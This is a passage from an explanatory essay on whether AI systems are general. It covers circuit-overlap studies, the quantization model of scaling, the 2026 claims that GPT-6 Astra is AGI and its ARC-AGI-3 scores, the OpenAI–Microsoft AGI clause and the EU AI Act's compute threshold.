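The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani found circuits with two standard methods and scored their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56. A claim that two tasks share a circuit therefore needs support from more than one method.

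Tasks can also have more in common than the overlap between their circuits suggests. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap, even between tasks that both concern the form of language. Yet a circuit for one of these language-form tasks could do another of them better than it could do a reasoning or knowledge task, so different parts of a model may be doing similar work. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes six instruction-following tasks that divide the work between attention heads and neurons in the same way but mostly use different heads and neurons.

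Conversely, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studied the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt, found that searches on different tasks returned different attention heads, but that these heads shared a component whose effects carried over between tasks. Separate heads for each task could have produced the same tendency, so its appearance across tasks could not alone have shown that they share machinery.

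All this evidence covers a small part of what models do. Forty-six tasks is a lot for this kind of research, but few compared with the uses of a chatbot. The tasks also require only a short answer, with no reasoning written out first. They would probably miss any general procedure a model has for planning, checking and retrying over thousands of words, like the habit that seemed to transfer from Countdown. The open models Han and colleagues used date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest models now may be organised differently.

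### How separate skills can produce a smooth trend

As developers make models larger, the average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. It is tempting to read this as one general ability growing. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show that a long list of separate skills can produce the same curve. Their model makes three assumptions:

- What a network has to learn divides into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. The network either has a skill or lacks it.
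- Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network gets further down the same list.
- The need for skills follows a power law. The kth skill on the list is needed in proportion to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

If α = 1, need is proportional to 1/k². The total need is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.645. The first skill therefore meets 1/1.645 = 61 per cent of the need, the second 15 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent.

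| Skills learned | Share of need still unmet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

If the network always succeeds when it has the necessary skill and always fails when it doesn't, its error rate is the share of cases that need a skill it hasn't learned. Beyond the first few skills, learning ten times as many cuts the error rate to about a tenth. The network learns each skill all at once, but the hundredth lowers the overall error rate by only 0.006 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

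In this example, a larger network would beat a smaller one on almost any broad test, even though no skill helps with any other. A smooth general trend is therefore no evidence of a general mechanism. Thomson made a similar argument about people. The trend doesn't rule out a general mechanism either, since one of the skills might itself be broad, like a concept of "opposite" that works in three languages.

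### Evidence for and against the model

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 tasks. In each task, a small network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some tasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total error fell smoothly. So the process can happen in a real network, at least when the data have the structure assumed in the model.

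For language, they used seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters. Among the six smallest, the fall in error matched an α of 0.083, but the largest did not fit the trend. At that α, learning ten times as many skills would cut the error by only 17 per cent, and the most useful skill would meet about 8 per cent of the need rather than 61.

They then looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 words that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those on which further training would change the model's parameters in similar ways. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, a graph of group size against rank, with logarithmic scales, should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the same range would fit any α from half to five times the measured one,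 so the test was easy to pass.

Predictions of individual words are harder to explain. For most words, the error fell at several model sizes instead of one, so the theory works only if most predictions draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, which fits poorly with the training experiments in which practice at logic puzzles improved maths. They suggest that skills may instead depend on one another in a hierarchy.

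*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. The paper's "Domino" model seems to fit published results on training better. The two differ on how networks learn skills, but both assume that separate skills exist.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming that how often skills are needed also follows one. Instead, the power law comes from how long a network takes to get past barriers of varying height as it learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory of Michaud and colleagues to explain why making a model larger helps less when developers run short of new text. It proposes that a larger model has room for more rare skills but cannot learn them by training repeatedly on text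 in which they hardly ever appear.

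## Cases in which someone had to decide whether a system is general

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote without reservation that "AGI has arrived."

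AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the wording it gives, "systems generally smarter than humans", is not the charter's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected that everyone would recognise the moment AGI arrived. He now thought that for most people the threshold might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

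Huang had already announced AGI in March. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman had not said the business must stay that valuable. Few researchers accept that criterion, but the March claim at least had one. Huang also had a financial interest in the September claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and his post mentioned that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were about to come online. The claim may still be right, but his word alone is poor evidence for it.

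### Astra's scores

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found no generally accepted test. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed abilities, and the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. Astra's scores on recent benchmarks varied widely.

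| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

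吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), concludes that Astra matches or beats people on tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, but often fails in long, vaguely specified work. That may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it, because AutomationBench may be harder for everyone.

Comparing two models on the same tests avoids this problem. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced, although the two had different strengths. Astra invented facts less often, and its rating for long pieces of knowledge work rose by about 80 Elo points, enough to win roughly 61 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with its predecessor. But it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning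 over long documents.

Astra's apparent level also depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate was enough, but for only about 70 minutes if 80 per cent was required.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

The score that most supported the claims came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two setups.

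In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI provides to its customers. ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
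| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving the reasoning made far more difference than increasing the effort. With the effort set to "none", Astra did better in the second setup than it did at maximum effort in the first. The second setup was also cheaper to run, at about $19,000 for the best score compared with $26,000 in the first.

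A defender of the higher figure can say that it is the fairer comparison with people. Someone playing an unfamiliar game remembers the last move without writing it down, so a model that loses everything except its notes has a handicap that no human player had. Brockman similarly thinks it is a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt.

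The standard setup is better for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same interface. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published this comparison itself, later pointed out that the two figures came from different setups. With the same setup, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

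Other models can also gain a lot from the software around them. Nvidia built software that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Opus 5 could evidently work out the games, given enough help in organising its attempts. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("AGI won't arrive the way we imagine") compares this to a plant that grows tall in one soil and short in another with the same genes. The essay proposes that testers publish a range of results for each model in different surroundings instead of a single rank. This is sensible, because neither 62.7 nor 99.9 is the "true" score.

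### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, but it acknowledges that the best models now learn the games within the human range of efficiency.

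ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's games cover only a narrow part of that. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. None of this is true of learning to run a school. ARC Prize had also warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's result.

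Failure on ARC-AGI-3 would be stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than success would be for it, because an AI that could learn anything a person can should be able to learn these games, but one that learns them may be unable to learn much else. Huxiu notes that Astra invented a compact notation for tracking the games but did not keep it afterwards, so it did not build up a skill across tasks as a person might.

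By November 2026 the benchmark could no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98. Other new models have very uneven records. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released the same month, scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC benchmark and 81.7 on the second, but only 2.6 on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the difference between models may come from how they were tested, because the 99.95 per cent listed for GPT-6 cannot be from the standard setup.

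The leading models have overcome one conspicuous weakness. Their abilities may still be uneven in other areas, but a test on which they all score nearly 100 per cent cannot show this.

### Which system the claim is about

Within days of these claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Independent experts had not yet examined the proof. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced it, and that Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof therefore supports the claims about Astra less than it first seemed to.

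Anyone who claims that a system is general should say what the system includes before adding up its successes. Discovering the proof is not one of Astra's abilities, but it is an ability of everything OpenAI runs, taken as a single system. Defining a system that broadly would also make a company with ten unrelated narrow programs a general system. The ARC setups raise the same question on a smaller scale, because the system could be the model alone or the model plus its memory software.

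In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, written in December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten tasks to settle a bet. They rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, reasoning that people also need practice before they can write a good screenplay. Their guideline for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Four tasks are things they expect of ordinary adults:

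- following a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing an accurate short biography
- learning an unfamiliar video game within hours

Two of the tasks, writing sound legal briefs and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require an expert. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

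Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. An ordinary adult or an expert can do only six of the tasks, so a system must also do at least two of the four hardest to pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the list is meant to define generality, because almost every human would fail. The bet is more reasonable if passing is meant only as strong evidence of generality, since a system that passed would be hard to dismiss as narrow.

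Marcus had replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and calling the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His own list has definite tasks, but it relies on a panel of judges with broad discretion, who may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

### Disagreement among researchers

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can respond to an unlimited range of requests. He adds that language and reasoning are cleanly separated in people but not in these models. The experiments by Han and colleagues count against this last point, because disabling the neurons that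 mattered most for language barely affected other kinds of task. But the range of possible requests is just as wide whether or not language and reasoning are separate.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, reports that four scholars there, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, also concluded that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies to such claims that good benchmark scores, even across many tasks, are not enough. He thinks current systems still lack flexibility and reliability, and cites evidence that only a minority of firms have gained much financially from AI. That evidence is indirect, because a firm can use a capable system badly and fail to profit from it.

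AGI pioneer Joscha Bach wants a system that has read far less than people have and learns much better. Astra's results only partly meet that standard. It learned the ARC games in fewer moves than people, but only after a training run on more than 100,000 chips. It is an efficient learner if testers count only the moves, but it may be a very inefficient one if they also count what it learned beforehand, as Chollet's formula requires.

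Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a better argument against calling Astra superhuman than against calling it general. As an argument against generality it is rather weak, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very general.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales set a stricter test. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such gaps would show that Astra doesn't match every human ability, but it could still be general, since people are general and have gaps too.

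Two founders of Google DeepMind still placed AGI in the future. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", so even people who know the term well evidently set different thresholds for it.

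The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares reaching AGI to driving into a region with vague borders. Someone driving from Seattle to Chicago, for example, certainly ends up in the Midwest, but nobody can say at which mile she entered it. Brockman, who grew up in North Dakota, told Stratechery that he thinks the state is part of the Midwest, and people can disagree with him about that while agreeing on where North Dakota is. Similarly, the disagreement over Astra doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu suggests it does because a real arrival would end the argument.

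Irving's comparison explains how Brockman could hesitate between three successive models without being evasive. It works less well for a system with uneven capabilities, because a car is in only one place, while Astra may be far inside the region in mathematics and still outside it in office work.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI long gave Microsoft rights that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI, so money depended on a term with no clear definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite a leaked document in which the companies used a financial criterion, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of breadth, because a product can be very profitable without being a general AI system, as the iPhone is, and a general system that its owner gave away would not reach the threshold.

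In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay. An independent panel was a sensible way to handle this conflict of interest, but it did not make the concept of AGI more exact, because the experts would still have had to apply a contractual definition to a particular system.

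The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced them with calendar dates, which don't measure anything about AI but are clear to both sides. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs until 2032, and the revenue payments run until 2030. Directions on Microsoft (2026) quotes the new terms, which make the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

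By the time Astra appeared, no payment depended on whether it was AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said, according to Huxiu, that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. A year earlier, the same remark at a press briefing could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

### The European Union's "significant generality"

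The European Union needs a criterion for generality because its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Suppliers must, among other things, document such models and publish a summary of the training data. The definition treats generality as breadth, but it does not list the tasks or set a pass mark.

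The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore add a test that a company can apply before it has run a single benchmark. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Meta trained its Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens. Training the version with 7 billion parameters took an estimated 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations, just below the threshold, and training the version with 13 billion took 1.6 × 10²³, just above it. The larger model is better at many tasks, but both can attempt the same kinds, so the threshold has little to do with breadth.

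The Commission treats the figure as an indication rather than a strict rule. A model that exceeds it but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, does not count as general-purpose. A model that falls below it may still count if it is general enough. In these cases the regulator has to judge the model's breadth directly, using the Act's vague wording.

Computation is a reasonable first filter. Models trained with more computation on varied text tend to do better on nearly every test. A developer can also estimate the amount in advance and cannot change it by preparing the model for particular questions. But the link between computation and performance weakens as training methods improve, because a later model may do everything that Llama 2 does with a fraction of the operations. The threshold also applies only to the model, not to the software around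 it, so Astra's training computation is the same whether it scores 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.
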